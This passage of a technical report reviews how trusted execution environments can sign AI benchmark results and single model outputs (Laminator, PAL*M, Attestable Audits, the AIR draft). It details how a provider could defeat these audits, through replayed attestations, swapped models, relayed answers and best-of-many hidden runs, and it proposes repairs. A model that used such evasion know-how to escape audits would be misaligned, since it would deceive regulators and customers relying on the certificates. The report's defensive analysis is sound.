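| Software, nonce and session key, signed by a chip on the verifier's list | Compromise a listed chip, or run approved code that passes questions to another model |

A verifier who only wants to know a benchmark score can ignore relay, because it doesn't matter which genuine machine ran the test. Relay matters when customers use the certificate to judge the service they are talking to.

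That customer can keep the auditor's certificate from March and ask the server for a fresh statement about the model it has loaded:

$$\text{ReportData} = H(r,\ pk,\ H(M_1))$$

The customer checks that $r$ is its own nonce, that $pk$ is the key of the current connection, that the signing chip is on its list, and that $H(M_1)$ is the same in both documents. Meta already has Cloudflare log a hash of its language model while keeping the weights private, so an auditor could sign a test result for that hash. But the hash would have to cover the model completely, and Hess and colleagues found that Meta's hashes of private files did not preserve the file structure. Meta left this low-severity problem unresolved.

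A chip the customer can identify has to sign the nonce, the session key and the model hash together, under one signature. With separate signatures, the provider could combine the nonce and model hash from the tested machine with the session key from the untested one.

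## Signed benchmark results in Laminator and Attestable Audits

A customer who compares model hashes this way still depends on the auditor's March certificate. An auditor who runs the test on its own machine needs a copy of the model's weights, which providers of closed models don't share. Two research systems, Laminator and Attestable Audits, remove the need for that copy by running the test inside a TEE and having the TEE's processor sign the score.

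### What Laminator signs

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, start from model cards, the short documents in which companies describe how they trained a model and how well it scores. The provider writes the card, so readers have to take its word for the figures. Laminator backs the figures with a signature from Intel SGX, a TEE that protects part of a single program's memory. Inside it, a Python script called the measurer loads a model and a test set, computes the accuracy, and asks for a signature on the outcome:

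$$\text{Sign}_{\text{TEE}}(\text{AccAtt},\ H(M),\ H(D),\ R), \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[M(x_i) = y_i]$$

The test set $D$ has $N$ inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and the bracket is 1 when the model's output matches the label and 0 otherwise. The tag AccAtt stands for "accuracy attestation". The test code isn't in the formula, but SGX adds a hash of the program's initial memory to everything it signs, and in Laminator that hash also covers the script and its libraries. So the signature covers the model, code, data and result, as the auditor's certificate does.

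A similar statement, the input-model-output attestation, covers a single answer $a$ to an input $q$:

$$\text{Sign}_{\text{TEE}}(\text{IOAtt},\ H(M),\ H(q),\ H(a)), \qquad a = M(q)$$

With it, the provider can't alter the answer on its way to the customer, or later deny that the model gave it.

These hashes are useful only if they match the files the test used. The operator controls the disk and could supply one file for hashing and another for the test. Laminator therefore hashes each file while reading it into protected memory, and the test uses that copy.

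In Duddu and colleagues' adversary model, the provider controls everything on the machine outside the TEE, including the operating system. The provider may lie about the training data, inflate the accuracy, or attribute an answer to the wrong model. The verifier trusts the hardware maker's key and certifiers who vouch for facts that no program can compute, such as where a data set came from. The researchers leave it to the hardware maker to deal with attacks that extract signing keys from the chip. Their list of false claims doesn't cover the case where a provider shows a true but old statement.

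### Chaining attestations

Knowing that a certain model produced an answer is of little use to a customer who doesn't know how good the model is. Laminator's verifier therefore joins statements that contain the same hash:

1. A certifier signs that the data set with hash $H(D)$ is a recognised test.
2. The accuracy attestation shows that the model with hash $H(M)$ scored $R$ on the data with hash $H(D)$.
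3. The input-model-output attestation shows that the model with hash $H(M)$ answered $a$ to $q$.

The customer can conclude that the answer came from a model that scored $R$ on a recognised test. Further statements can extend the chain back to, for example, the training set and the proportion of women in it. The verifier also keeps a list of which measured program may issue which kind of statement, so a program approved to test accuracy can't issue statements about training data.

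If customers insist on a signed statement with every answer, they can use the chain to detect a provider that swaps models after the test. The statements for version 2's answers contain $H(M_2)$, which appears in no accuracy attestation. This works even if the accuracy attestation is a year old. But the hashes don't show when each statement was made, or whether the test is still in force.

### What Laminator costs

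Duddu and colleagues tested six classifiers with between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters on an ordinary processor without a GPU. For an accuracy attestation, the hardware took 22 to 27 milliseconds to sign, and Laminator added at most 0.35% to the running time. Testing the larger of two film-review classifiers took almost 109 minutes, and Laminator added 0.14 seconds.

Signing each answer separately takes a long time relative to producing it, because small models answer so quickly. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds per answer, including loading, and attestation raised this about fortyfold. For the other five models, attestation added between 40% and 369% to the time per answer.

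The researchers suggest signing answers in batches. Alternatively, the TEE can create a key pair when it starts, have the hardware attest to the public key once, and then sign each answer in software. Software signing still adds 17% to 117% overhead, calculated from the times they report in milliseconds. Their table mislabels the ratios 0.17 and 1.17 as percentages. However, each answer would still need its own challenge, and anyone who copied the private key could sign answers without a TEE.

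### The missing challenge

Neither formula contains a nonce or a date. The paper's discussion covers side channels, GPUs and further kinds of attestation, but not freshness or replay. Duddu and colleagues write that Laminator introduces no cryptographic protocol and inherits its security from the TEE's attestation. That attestation doesn't add protection against replay, because the TEE signs whatever data the program supplies. Laminator runs on a software layer called Gramine. According to Gramine's documentation, *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, the program itself writes the user data before the processor generates its report. A small change to the script would therefore let the measurer include a nonce, as long as the verifier had a way to send one.

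The omission is harmless for a claim about a result. For example, the larger of two models that predict income from census data scored 81.09%, and the same weights would get that score a year later.

A verifier who has ordered a new run can't tell if the provider sends an old statement instead, because the new one would contain the same hashes. If the model is deterministic, the score would also be the same, so the verifier at least learns the right score. If the model samples its answers at random, the provider can choose an old run that scored well. If a rule requires a new test every year, the provider can skip it and resend an old statement.

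The verifier can close this gap without changing the format by choosing an input that nobody could have predicted. For example, a customer can add 128 random bits, written as text, to a question to form $q$. The signature covers $H(q)$, and nobody can compute the model's answer to $q$ before seeing $q$, so the run must have started after the customer asked. An ordinary question doesn't guarantee this because the provider may already have a signed answer to it. However, random text may change a language model's answer, and a model that takes 42 facts about a person as input has no field for it.

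An auditor can do the same with a whole test by keeping a secret pool of 10,000 questions and drawing 1,000 of them at random for each run. There are more than $10^{1400}$ possible selections, so an earlier run will not have used the same one, and $H(D)$ serves as the challenge. However, some selections are harder than others. For a model that gets about half the pool right, the score would vary by about 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) from this alone.

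Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend the approach to large language models and do add a challenge. Three of the five researchers also worked on Laminator. Their system, PAL\*M, uses a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX together with an Nvidia GPU. Whoever requests a run sends the operation, the challenge $c$ and the inputs together. After the run, the program puts these values into the signed report:

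$$\text{ReportData} = (\text{operation},\ c,\ H(\text{inputs}),\ H(\text{outputs}))$$

The researchers checked a formal model of the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches all possible executions of a protocol for attacks. In the model, the program receives the challenge before it runs the operation. They proved that whenever a verifier accepts a report, the program has previously received the same operation, inputs and challenge. The properties they proved don't rule out a verifier accepting the same report twice, so the verifier still needs a list of used challenges.

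Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a timestamp as the challenge for most statements, because many verifiers may read the same statement later and can't each send a nonce in advance. For single answers they prefer a nonce, to stop the provider from picking a favourable run. But a nonce only rules out runs made before the verifier issued it. Until it expires, the provider can run the same prompt repeatedly with the same nonce and show the answer it likes best.

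### The three protocols of Attestable Audits

In Laminator, the provider supplies both the model and the test data. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits to keep the auditor's test secret from the provider and the provider's weights secret from the auditor. Both parties send encrypted files to a TEE on a third party's machine.

All three protocols use a key pair $(pk, sk)$ that the TEE creates after it starts. The TEE publishes an attestation containing $pk$. Each party checks that the measurement belongs to an approved program, then encrypts its files so that only this TEE can read them.

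The optional Prepare protocol produces a smaller copy of the model. The provider uploads $M$, and the TEE quantises it by storing the weights with fewer bits. The TEE then returns the smaller model $M_q$ to the provider and publishes a signed statement containing $H(M)$ and $H(M_q)$ in a transparency log. The provider can then have $M_q$ audited and deploy $M$.

Schnabl and colleagues regard the audit of $M_q$ as a valid approximation for $M$, but the signature only shows that the TEE made $M_q$ from $M$. In their measurements, the quantised model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while the original scored 58.9%. Part of the gap may come from different context sizes. The two models were closer on a toxicity benchmark, where 2.4% and 2.6% of their answers were toxic.

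The audit protocol then produces the score:

1. The provider uploads $M_q$, and the auditor uploads the test code $C$ and data $D$.
2. The TEE opens a sandbox, an isolated area from which the test code can't interfere with the rest of the program, and runs the test there.
3. The test code returns one aggregate result $R$.
4. The TEE signs $H(M_q)$, $H(C, D)$ and $R$, publishes the statement in the log, and shuts down.

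According to the paper's text, the signature covers $R$, but the signing step in its printed listing includes only the two hashes, and the TEE publishes $R$ separately. If a developer followed the listing literally, the machine's operator could publish a different score next to a genuine signature.

The inference protocol ties a user's answer to the audit:

1. The TEE downloads the signed statements from the log, creates a new key pair, and attests to the public key together with those statements.
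2. The provider uploads $M$. The TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one.
3. The user checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt $q$.
4. The TEE runs the model and returns the answer $a$ with a signature over $H(M)$, $q$, $a$ and $R$.

The user can look up $H(M)$ in the log. If the auditor tested the smaller copy, the lookup takes two steps, from $H(M)$ to $H(M_q)$ and then to $R$. A provider that loads version 2 fails the hash check, and one that answers from an ordinary server can't produce the signature. The user's software must therefore reject any unsigned answer. The user can also keep the signed answer and show a regulator that a model with a good score gave a harmful reply.

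The attestation at the start of the inference protocol contains a key but no nonce, as in WhatsApp's original design. Someone who copied $sk$ from one TEE could pose as that TEE and read users' prompts. But they couldn't sign their own answers, because every answer needs a new signature from the hardware.

A more serious weakness of the audit protocol is that the operator can reuse an old statement. If the auditor uploads the same files as last year and the model hasn't changed, last year's statement contains the right hashes. The signed result doesn't include $pk$, so the auditor can't tell which year's TEE produced it. A secret test prevents this the first time it is used, when the upload works as a challenge because nobody can have run the test before.

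### Speed and cost of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a GPU that ran the model at 16 bits:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
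| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the test in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as on the ordinary processor (5.80 / 2.61), mainly because the enclave needs a larger rented machine. The ordinary processor costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU (2.61 / 0.12), so the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's introduction and conclusion give 21.7 as the ratio between the enclave prototype and the GPU, which doesn't match the prices in its table.

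The slow speed also affects freshness, because a nonce that the verifier sends before the run has to stay valid until the run ends. The median answer on the summarisation benchmark was 38 tokens long. At 1.84 tokens a second, 500 answers of that length take almost three hours.

Newer hardware removes most of the delay. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a protected GPU to cost as little as five times as much as an unprotected one. On such hardware, Chantasantitam and colleagues ran all 57 MMLU subjects on Llama-3.1-8B in 7.93 minutes, against 7.73 minutes without PAL\*M's hashing and signing. Both runs used the protected machine, so the comparison leaves out any slowdown from the protection itself. Attesting to a single answer took 43 seconds instead of 15, because the program hashed the whole 15-gigabyte model first. A chat session of 50 prompts needed that hash only once and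 took 256 seconds instead of 227.

### A repaired audit protocol

The following repair adds replay prevention, which the protocols printed in Attestable Audits lack. The repair is this report's own proposal and has no implementation or formal proof. The verifier is the party that orders the run, usually the auditor.

1. The verifier generates a nonce $r$ of 128 random bits, notes the time $t_0$, and sends $r$ to the machine's operator.
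2. The TEE's program starts and takes $r$ as its first input. It accepts no other nonce after that. It then creates the key pair $(pk, sk)$ and a random run identifier $u$, and the processor signs

$$A_{\text{start}} = \text{Sign}_{\text{TEE}}(\text{start},\ r,\ u,\ pk)$$

3. The verifier checks $A_{\text{start}}$, records $u$ and $pk$ as the only run it will accept for this nonce, and publishes $A_{\text{start}}$ in the log.
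4. The provider and the auditor compare $A_{\text{start}}$ with the log entry and upload the model and the test, encrypted under $pk$.
5. The program hashes the files as it reads them, runs the test from the first question, and obtains $R$.
6. The processor signs the result, and the program erases $sk$ and stops:

$$A_{\text{result}} = \text{Sign}_{\text{TEE}}(\text{result},\ r,\ u,\ pk,\ H(M),\ H(C),\ H(D),\ R)$$

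7. The verifier checks that both signatures come from the approved program and that $r$, $u$ and $pk$ match its record. It also checks that less than the permitted time $T$ has passed since $t_0$, and that it hasn't already accepted a result for $r$.

The permitted time has to cover the whole test plus a margin. If $t_{\text{key}}$ is the moment when the program creates the key pair and $t_{\text{load}}$ the moment when it has received the files, then

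$$t_0 < t_{\text{key}} < t_{\text{load}} \le t_{\text{start}} \le t_{\text{end}} \le t_{\text{sign}}$$

The program creates the key only after receiving $r$, so the key can't exist before the verifier generates $r$. The test can't start without the files, which arrive encrypted under that key. The run and its signature are therefore fresh.

Someone still has to read the measured program's code to confirm that it can't load a saved score and that it signs only the result of the test it has just run. The test code has to be checked too, because it could return a fixed 96%, which the program would then sign. In Attestable Audits, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data beforehand, which gives the regulator a chance to notice a fixed score.

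### Why the nonce has to come first

Adding $r$ only to the final signature would be simpler, but it would let the provider finish a run on Monday and have the TEE sign the score with Friday's nonce. The provider could also choose which of several runs to have signed.

If the test is a public benchmark, the provider can upload it without the auditor's help. It can run the benchmark in ten TEEs, wait for them all to finish, and send each one a nonce it chose, which makes the TEE sign and reveal its score. When the verifier's nonce arrives, the provider passes it to the TEE with the highest score, and the signature and nonce are both correct. In Schnabl and colleagues' three runs of the quantised model, showing only the best would have overstated the average accuracy by 1.7 points. A program that signs only once would stop the provider from seeing the scores before choosing a TEE, but the run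 could still be old.

In the repaired protocol, the provider must commit to a run before anyone knows its score. The provider can still start ten TEEs with the same $r$, but each has a different $u$ and $pk$, and the verifier records only one pair. If the test is secret, the auditor encrypts it only for the recorded key, so the other nine TEEs can't decrypt it.

The provider can still suppress a bad result by claiming that the machine crashed, which leaves the verifier with a start statement but no result. The log contains every start statement the verifier accepted, so outsiders can count the missing results too. An auditor could decide in advance to treat a second crash as a failed test.

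Attacks that copy the TEE's state are harder to prevent. If the operator could save the state halfway through the test and restore it later, they could repeat the random sampling until the score improved. The restored state would contain the same $r$, $u$ and $pk$, so preventing this requires a counter that the operator can't restore with the rest of the state.

The inference protocol needs a similar repair. The customer sends its own nonce $r'$ at the start of the session, and the processor signs it together with the session key $pk'$. Each answer then comes with

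$$\text{Sign}_{\text{TEE}}(\text{answer},\ r',\ pk',\ H(M),\ q,\ a)$$

The score $R$ doesn't need to be in this signature, because the customer can look it up in the log under $H(M)$ and see at the same time whether the auditor has withdrawn it.

### Withdrawn audits

Schnabl and colleagues mention revoking TEE software with known vulnerabilities but don't describe how to withdraw an audit. If a test's questions leaked, the TEE in their inference protocol would keep downloading the outdated result and signing it with each new answer.

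Striking an audit from the log can't mean deleting it, because the log only grows. The auditor has to add a new entry instead:

$$\text{Sign}_{\text{auditor}}(\text{withdrawn},\ H(C),\ H(D),\ t_w)$$

Here $t_w$ is the date from which results on this test no longer count. The entry refers to the test rather than to one certificate, so it applies to every model scored on that test. If the test leaks, $t_w$ is the date of the leak. Results logged earlier can still count, since their log date shows that the provider had fixed the model by then. A nonce can't show this, because it only shows that a run began after a certain time. If the auditor finds an error in the test code, it sets $t_w$ to the date of the first result, which withdraws every result.

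Only the auditor's key should be able to sign a withdrawal, or the provider could cancel results it didn't like. The customer also has to see the withdrawal in the log. If the TEE checks the log, the operator could give it a copy from before the withdrawal, because the operator carries the TEE's network traffic. The customer's software is better suited to checking the log, because it has a clock and an internet connection that the provider doesn't control.

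## Signed receipts for single model outputs

Laminator, PAL\*M and Attestable Audits can all sign a single answer, but each uses its own format, so a customer would need separate software to check each one. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format. An AIR receipt is a file, usually under a kilobyte, that a program in a TEE signs after answering one request.

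AIR is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Its sole author, Tsyrulnikov, works for the company Cyntrisec and intends it as an informational document, like RFC 9334. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless the author renews them. Version 02 is dated July 5, 2026 and expires on January 6, 2027. No later version had appeared by early October.

### What a receipt contains

Leaving out the minor fields, a receipt is

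$$\text{Sign}_{sk}(H(M),\ H(q),\ H(a),\ H(A),\ t_{\text{issue}},\ u,\ n,\ r)$$

where $M$ is the model, $q$ the request, $a$ the response and $A$ the TEE's attestation document. The program also writes the time $t_{\text{issue}}$ at which it finished the answer, a unique identifier $u$ and a sequence number $n$. If the verifier sent a nonce $r$, the program includes that too. The minor fields include the model's name and version, the running time, the peak memory use and a copy of the TEE's measurements.

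The model hash can cover a single weights file, several files joined in a fixed order, or a list of separate hashes for the weights, tokenizer and configuration. An optional field records which method the program used. Without it, a verifier can compare the hash with one it already has but can't recompute it from the files. The hash identifies the files on disk, but the program may quantise the weights or use other shortcuts after loading them, so the model that runs can differ numerically from the one that was hashed.

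Anyone who kept the request and response can recompute their hashes. The program decides which bytes count as the request, and they may differ from the bytes the model processes. The format has no separate hash for a hidden system prompt and no field for the sampling temperature. Tsyrulnikov is considering adding both in a later version. He notes that a verifier usually couldn't confirm the sampling settings by repeating the request, because models on GPUs don't reproduce their output bit for bit.

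The receipt contains only a hash of the attestation document, so the verifier has to obtain the document separately.

### Tying the signing key to the TEE

AIR uses the shortcut that Duddu and colleagues suggested for Laminator. The hardware attests to a public key $pk$ that the program created inside the TEE, and the program signs receipts with the matching private key $sk$.

On Amazon's Nitro enclaves, the program puts $pk$ in the user data field of the attestation document, and the hardware signs the document. The verifier checks that signature against Amazon's root certificate and confirms that the key in the document verifies the receipt.

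On Intel TDX, the program includes $pk$ in the hash that fills the report data:

$$\text{ReportData} = H(\text{label},\ \text{platform},\ \text{version},\ pk_{\text{conn}},\ pk,\ r_s,\ e)$$

The label states what the hash is for, $pk_{\text{conn}}$ is the key of the encrypted connection, $r_s$ is the session nonce, and $e$ is an optional hash of further evidence. The verifier recomputes the hash from these values. If the receipt also contains a nonce, that nonce must equal $r_s$.

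Before hashing, the program prefixes the label, the keys and the nonce with their lengths. Without the lengths, different inputs can produce the same signed message. EigenCloud's *Verify Signature*, the documentation of a service that signs model outputs, describes a signature over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators. If the prompt is "Is this dose safe?" and the output is "Unsafe", the signature is also valid for the prompt "Is this dose safe?Un" and the output "safe". A third party who sees only the altered version can't detect the change.

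The receipt key must sign only receipts. If a program also used it to log in to another service by signing whatever challenge that service sends, an attacker running the service could send a false receipt as the challenge and get a valid signature on it. A program that needs to sign anything else must create a separate key and have the hardware attest to it.

A verifier is easy to deceive if it doesn't check that the key that signed the receipt matches the key in the attestation document. A provider could create a key on an ordinary computer and use it to sign invented receipts that include the hash of a genuine attestation document from someone's TEE. The receipt's signature and the document would both be valid, but the document would contain a different key. Tsyrulnikov describes a similar attack that uses a key copied out of a TEE.

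The program itself copies the measurements into the receipt, so the verifier has to check them too. It compares them byte for byte with the attestation document, then with its own list of approved programs. On TDX, the registers that identify the application are optional in the receipt, so the verifier has to require them. Otherwise, an unapproved program could omit the values that would identify it.

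### Rejecting duplicates by identifier

Each receipt has a 16-byte identifier, preferably random. The verifier stores the identifier of every receipt it accepts and rejects any receipt whose identifier it has already stored. A million identifiers take up 16 megabytes.

The list can stay short if the verifier also limits the age of receipts, accepting one only if

$$t_{\text{now}} - T \le t_{\text{issue}} \le t_{\text{now}} + \varepsilon$$

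where $T$ is the greatest age it allows and $\varepsilon$ covers small differences between clocks. The verifier can then delete an identifier once $t_{\text{issue}} + T$ has passed, because the age check will reject any later copy. Without an age limit, it has to keep every identifier forever.

A receipt's identifier is a better way to recognise duplicates than a hash of the whole file. Some signature-checking software accepts slightly altered versions of a valid signature, so an attacker could alter the signature on a copied receipt and thereby change the file's hash. A verifier that compares hashes would then take the copy for a new receipt. The identifier stays the same because it is part of the signed contents. Tsyrulnikov also prescribes a strict signature check that rejects such alterations.

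The list protects only the verifier that keeps it, so two customers with separate lists will each accept the same receipt once. A receipt can also be old when a verifier first sees it. If $T$ is a day, a receipt that the provider has held back for 20 hours still passes. The program could also sign one stored answer twice with different identifiers.

### Why the signer can't choose the nonce

A receipt's issue time is only as accurate as the program's clock. A Nitro enclave takes its time from the host machine, which the provider controls. A compromised program can also write any date and sign receipts in advance. Tsyrulnikov therefore treats a check of dates and identifiers as evidence of "recentness, not freshness".

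A nonce is stronger, provided the verifier chooses it and follows the length and randomness rules in RFC 9711. A nonce chosen by the signer doesn't show when they signed, because they could have picked it months earlier.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), another individual's Internet-Draft, has the software that runs the model generate the nonce. The customer checks that it hasn't seen the nonce before and that the timestamp is within 300 seconds. The nonce exposes duplicates, but a provider that expects a certain question can prepare the answer on Monday, date it Friday, release it on Friday, and pass both checks. Sharif suggests using an outside timestamping service to prevent false dates, but the provider could wait until Friday to submit Monday's answer to that service. The draft expired on October 2, 2026.

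The nonce is optional in AIR. Before concluding that a receipt came from a TEE, a verifier must check either a nonce it sent or its list of identifiers. This rule is lenient because a verifier can't tell from a list of identifiers when the program signed.

In Cyntrisec's own software, the customer sends the nonce along with the request. The program therefore has the nonce before the model starts, but it could still fetch a stored answer and sign it with the new nonce. The receipt offers a partial check, because it contains the running time $d$. The verifier can compute the start of the run and compare it with the moment $t_0$ at which it sent the nonce:

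$$t_{\text{issue}} - d > t_0$$

The program writes both numbers on the left, though, so the check catches an honest program that reuses answers and not a dishonest one.

### The sequence number

A program should raise the sequence number by one with each receipt, so that a withheld receipt leaves a gap. But the number resets when the program restarts, which lets a provider hide a bad answer. Suppose the provider asks a question and gets a bad answer with receipt number 1. It restarts the program, asks again and gets a good answer. The new receipt is also number 1, so a regulator who sees only the good answer finds no gap.

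Even without a restart, the program writes the number itself, so a compromised program can choose any value. Tsyrulnikov also allows operators who worry about tracking to write the same number every time. A gap can mean that a receipt got lost, but it isn't a reason to reject the others. Under the draft, the number is informational, and verifiers must not use it alone to detect replay. To bind the provider, a counter would have to survive restarts and stay out of the program's control. The next section covers such counters.

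### One receipt, two checks

Suppose a bank asks a model whether a loan application meets its lending rules. The model runs in a Nitro enclave that the provider started on June 1, 2026. On June 10 at 14:00:00, the bank sends the request with a nonce. At 14:00:06, it receives the response and a receipt showing an issue time of 14:00:05, a running time of 4 seconds and sequence number 212. A year later, the provider gives an auditor the same receipt, along with the attestation document, the request and the response.

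| Check | Bank, June 2026 | Auditor, June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt's signature, with the key in the attestation document | Valid | Valid |
| Measurements | On the approved list | On the approved list |
| Model hash | Equals the hash in the audit certificate | Equals the hash in the audit certificate |
| Request and response hashes | Match the bank's own copies | Match the copies from the provider |
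| Nonce | The one the bank sent | A random string of unknown origin |
| Time | 6 seconds on the bank's clock | A date that the program wrote |
| Identifier | Not on the bank's list | Not on the auditor's list |

The bank knows that someone signed the receipt after 14:00:00, because nobody knew the nonce before then. If the approved program works correctly and its key is still secret, the bank also knows that the program handled the request in those six seconds.

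The auditor can establish only the earliest date on which the receipt could have been signed. The receipt contains the hash of the attestation document, so it was signed after the enclave produced that document. The auditor can't tell how long after, because the provider could have left the enclave running until May 2027, set the host's clock back, and produced a receipt dated June 10, 2026. The bank could confirm that it generated the nonce at 14:00, but the auditor would then be relying on the bank's records. To judge the date without the bank, the auditor needs an outside record made at the time, such as an entry in a log that adds its own timestamp.

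The auditor also can't tell whether the provider has handed over all the receipts. If a receipt is numbered 212, 211 others probably came before it, but the provider may have restarted the program several times since, which would restart the numbering.

The auditor's check also works only if someone has saved the files. NanoGPT, a service that passes on receipts from the supplier RedPill, warns customers that receipts were gone within a day in its tests, and tells them to store each one as soon as the reply ends.

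### Old attestations and unproved answers

Programs usually request an attestation document when they start and then refer to it in every receipt. In the example, the document was nine days old when the bank received its receipt, so it shows only that the key belonged to an approved program on June 1. An attacker who copied $sk$ on June 5 could then sign receipts on an ordinary computer, as in the attack on WhatsApp's original design. The bank's nonce would not expose the attacker, because it is signed with the software key, not by the hardware. Tsyrulnikov mentions a fresh attestation for each session as a remedy but doesn't require one.

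The hashes also don't prove that the response came from the model. The signature shows only that the program wrote $H(M)$, $H(q)$ and $H(a)$ together in the receipt, not that $a = M(q)$. A dishonest program could forward the question to another model. It could also copy the audited model's hash from the certificate without loading the audited model. Tsyrulnikov lists the program's honesty as an assumption, so the verifier still depends on a review of the code.

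The receipt also does not cover the GPU. Even when a program issues receipts on a machine with an Nvidia H100 in protected mode, the attestation covers only the CPU's TEE, so operators cannot accurately present the receipt as evidence that the GPU's protection was on.

### Which fields a verifier can confirm

The signature covers every field equally, although some are facts that a verifier can confirm and others are merely what the program wrote. Tsyrulnikov therefore sorts the fields into three classes:

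| Class | Main fields | How a verifier can confirm them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-asserted | Issue time, identifier, sequence number, model name and version, running time, security mode | It can't |
| Externally corroborable | Model hash, request hash, response hash, nonce | By comparing them with something it already holds |
| Attestation-corroborable | Hash of the attestation document, measurements | By obtaining the attestation document and checking it |

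The security mode is a self-asserted field in which the program writes either "production" or "evaluation". A verifier that needs a production system rejects "evaluation", since an honest program has no reason to understate its status. The verifier must give no weight to "production", because any program can write that. Tsyrulnikov recalls that, for the same reason, the IETF group behind RFC 9711 removed a field in which devices rated their own security.

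External checks confirm more for some fields in the externally corroborable class than for others. A bank that recomputes the request hash from its own copy of the request confirms that the receipt is for that request. Comparing the model hash with an audit certificate confirms only that the program wrote the right hash. For a customer who worries that the provider has swapped models, the model hash is close to self-asserted until someone has checked how the measured program loads the model and computes the hash.

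The hash in a receipt can also reveal an output that is easy to guess. If a response is "yes" or "no", anyone who sees the receipt can hash both words and find out which it was. Hashing the output together with a secret random value, as in a commitment, prevents this, but an auditor then needs that value as well as the text.

### How close per-output certificates are to use

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use. One is a certificate for each output that ties it to the input, the model's weights and the TEE's configuration. Ansari checked documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, using copies dated May 22, 2026, and found that none of them offered such certificates. Ansari rates the certificates "requires R&D", the third of four levels, which means that important components are missing and deployment is roughly 5 to 10 years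 away.

The closest features to signed receipts found so far cover only part of the process. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning text so that its own servers can recognise the text when a customer sends it back, and Google does something similar. Neither signature gives an outsider evidence about which weights produced the final answer.

Running a model in a TEE is rated "near-term", or two to three years away, compared with 5 to 10 years for the certificates. Ansari attributes the TEE delay to companies' product decisions, because the hardware is already on the market. That makes the estimate for the certificates look long. PAL\*M already signs single answers from a language model on a protected GPU, although the model has only 8 billion parameters. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater repeated 7 of the 20 and agreed on 5, and the two disagreements concerned other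 mechanisms.

Companies outside Ansari's sample already issue receipts. Phala runs a gateway inside a TEE that forwards requests to models on other protected machines and signs a receipt for every response. The customer's software goes through these steps:

1. It sends a fresh nonce and checks the gateway's attestation, which lists the gateway's public keys.
2. It opens a connection that only a holder of one of those keys can complete, then sends the request.
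3. It fetches the receipt, checks the signature, and compares the request and response hashes with the exact bytes it sent and received.
4. It looks up the session that the receipt names, which holds the evidence about the machine behind the gateway, and checks that the serving time falls within the session's period of validity.

In an example from Phala's documentation, the gateway's attestation goes stale after an hour, so a copied key would be useful for less time than if the gateway were attested only at start-up. But the nonce is part of the attestation, and the steps for checking the receipt don't include a nonce. Someone who receives the receipt later has only the gateway's own record of when the output was served.

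Phala also warns that a check can succeed even if some suppliers behind the gateway haven't proved which weights they run or that their GPUs are tied to the attested machine. The receipts are therefore good evidence of what the customer and the gateway exchanged, but weaker evidence of which model answered. They don't meet Ansari's definition, which includes the weights.

Cohere, which sells attested deployments of its models, has the customer's software check a nonce or a short validity period before sending anything. This check covers the whole deployment rather than each answer.

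EigenCloud signs each output with its operator's key. The signed text contains no timestamp, nonce or identifier, so a provider can reuse an old signed answer whenever someone repeats a prompt.

AIR is still at the demonstration stage. Cyntrisec tested its software in February 2026 on Nitro, on Google's TDX machines, and on a Google machine with an H100. Only the Nitro version meets the draft's conditions for showing that a receipt came from a TEE, but Nitro is also the platform on which Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran so slowly. On Google's machines, the receipt refers to an attestation from start-up, but the signing key is in a different attestation, so a verifier may treat the receipt only as a signed log.

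## Counters that detect restored or copied run state

A provider can hide failed attempts even when its TEE runs exactly the program that the verifier approved and signs only true statements. The provider owns the machine, so it can return the program to an earlier saved state and run the test again, or run several copies at once. The sequence number in an AIR receipt doesn't reveal either of these, because the numbering starts again whenever the program restarts.

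### Why a restored program can't detect the change

A TEE loses its memory when the machine stops, so a program that has to survive a restart saves its state to disk. Intel SGX protects the saved file by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key that depends on the chip and the program's identity, so the provider can't read or edit it. But the provider can keep old copies. If it gives the program Monday's file on Friday, the file decrypts correctly, and nothing in it shows that a newer one exists. Replying to Sam5's question *SGX enclaves* on Intel's developer forum, an Intel employee confirmed that the processor doesn't directly protect against this and pointed to a separate counter.

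*No Forking Way* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes live cloning, which copies a running program together with its memory, from non-live cloning, which starts the same program again from the same files. SGX prevents live cloning by design but allows as many non-live clones as the machine has room for. All copies on one machine share the same sealing key and identity.

Both tricks work against the repaired audit protocol if its program saves its progress, for instance to protect a six-hour run from a power cut. The saved file contains the private key, the loaded test and the values the verifier recorded. The provider can restore it whenever a run seems to be going badly, or start ten copies from it and keep the best result.

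### The best of ten hidden attempts

Take the test with 1,000 dangerous requests and a pass mark of 96%. Suppose a model refuses each request with a probability of 95.4%, so that on average it falls just short. The number of refusals varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.954 \times 0.046} \approx 6.6$$

and the model reaches 960 refusals in about one run out of five. If $p$ is the chance of passing one run and the provider makes $k$ hidden attempts, the chance that at least one of them passes is

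$$1 - (1 - p)^k, \qquad 1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Two attempts already raise the chance from 20% to 36%, and 21 attempts raise it above 99%.

Hidden attempts also remove most of the certificate's value as evidence. Suppose a good model passes a single run 95% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. A pass is then 4.75 times as likely from the good model, so a verifier who thought the two equally likely beforehand can be 83% confident that the model is good. With ten hidden attempts, the good model almost certainly passes at least once, and the bad one does so 89% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.12 and the verifier's confidence to 53%.

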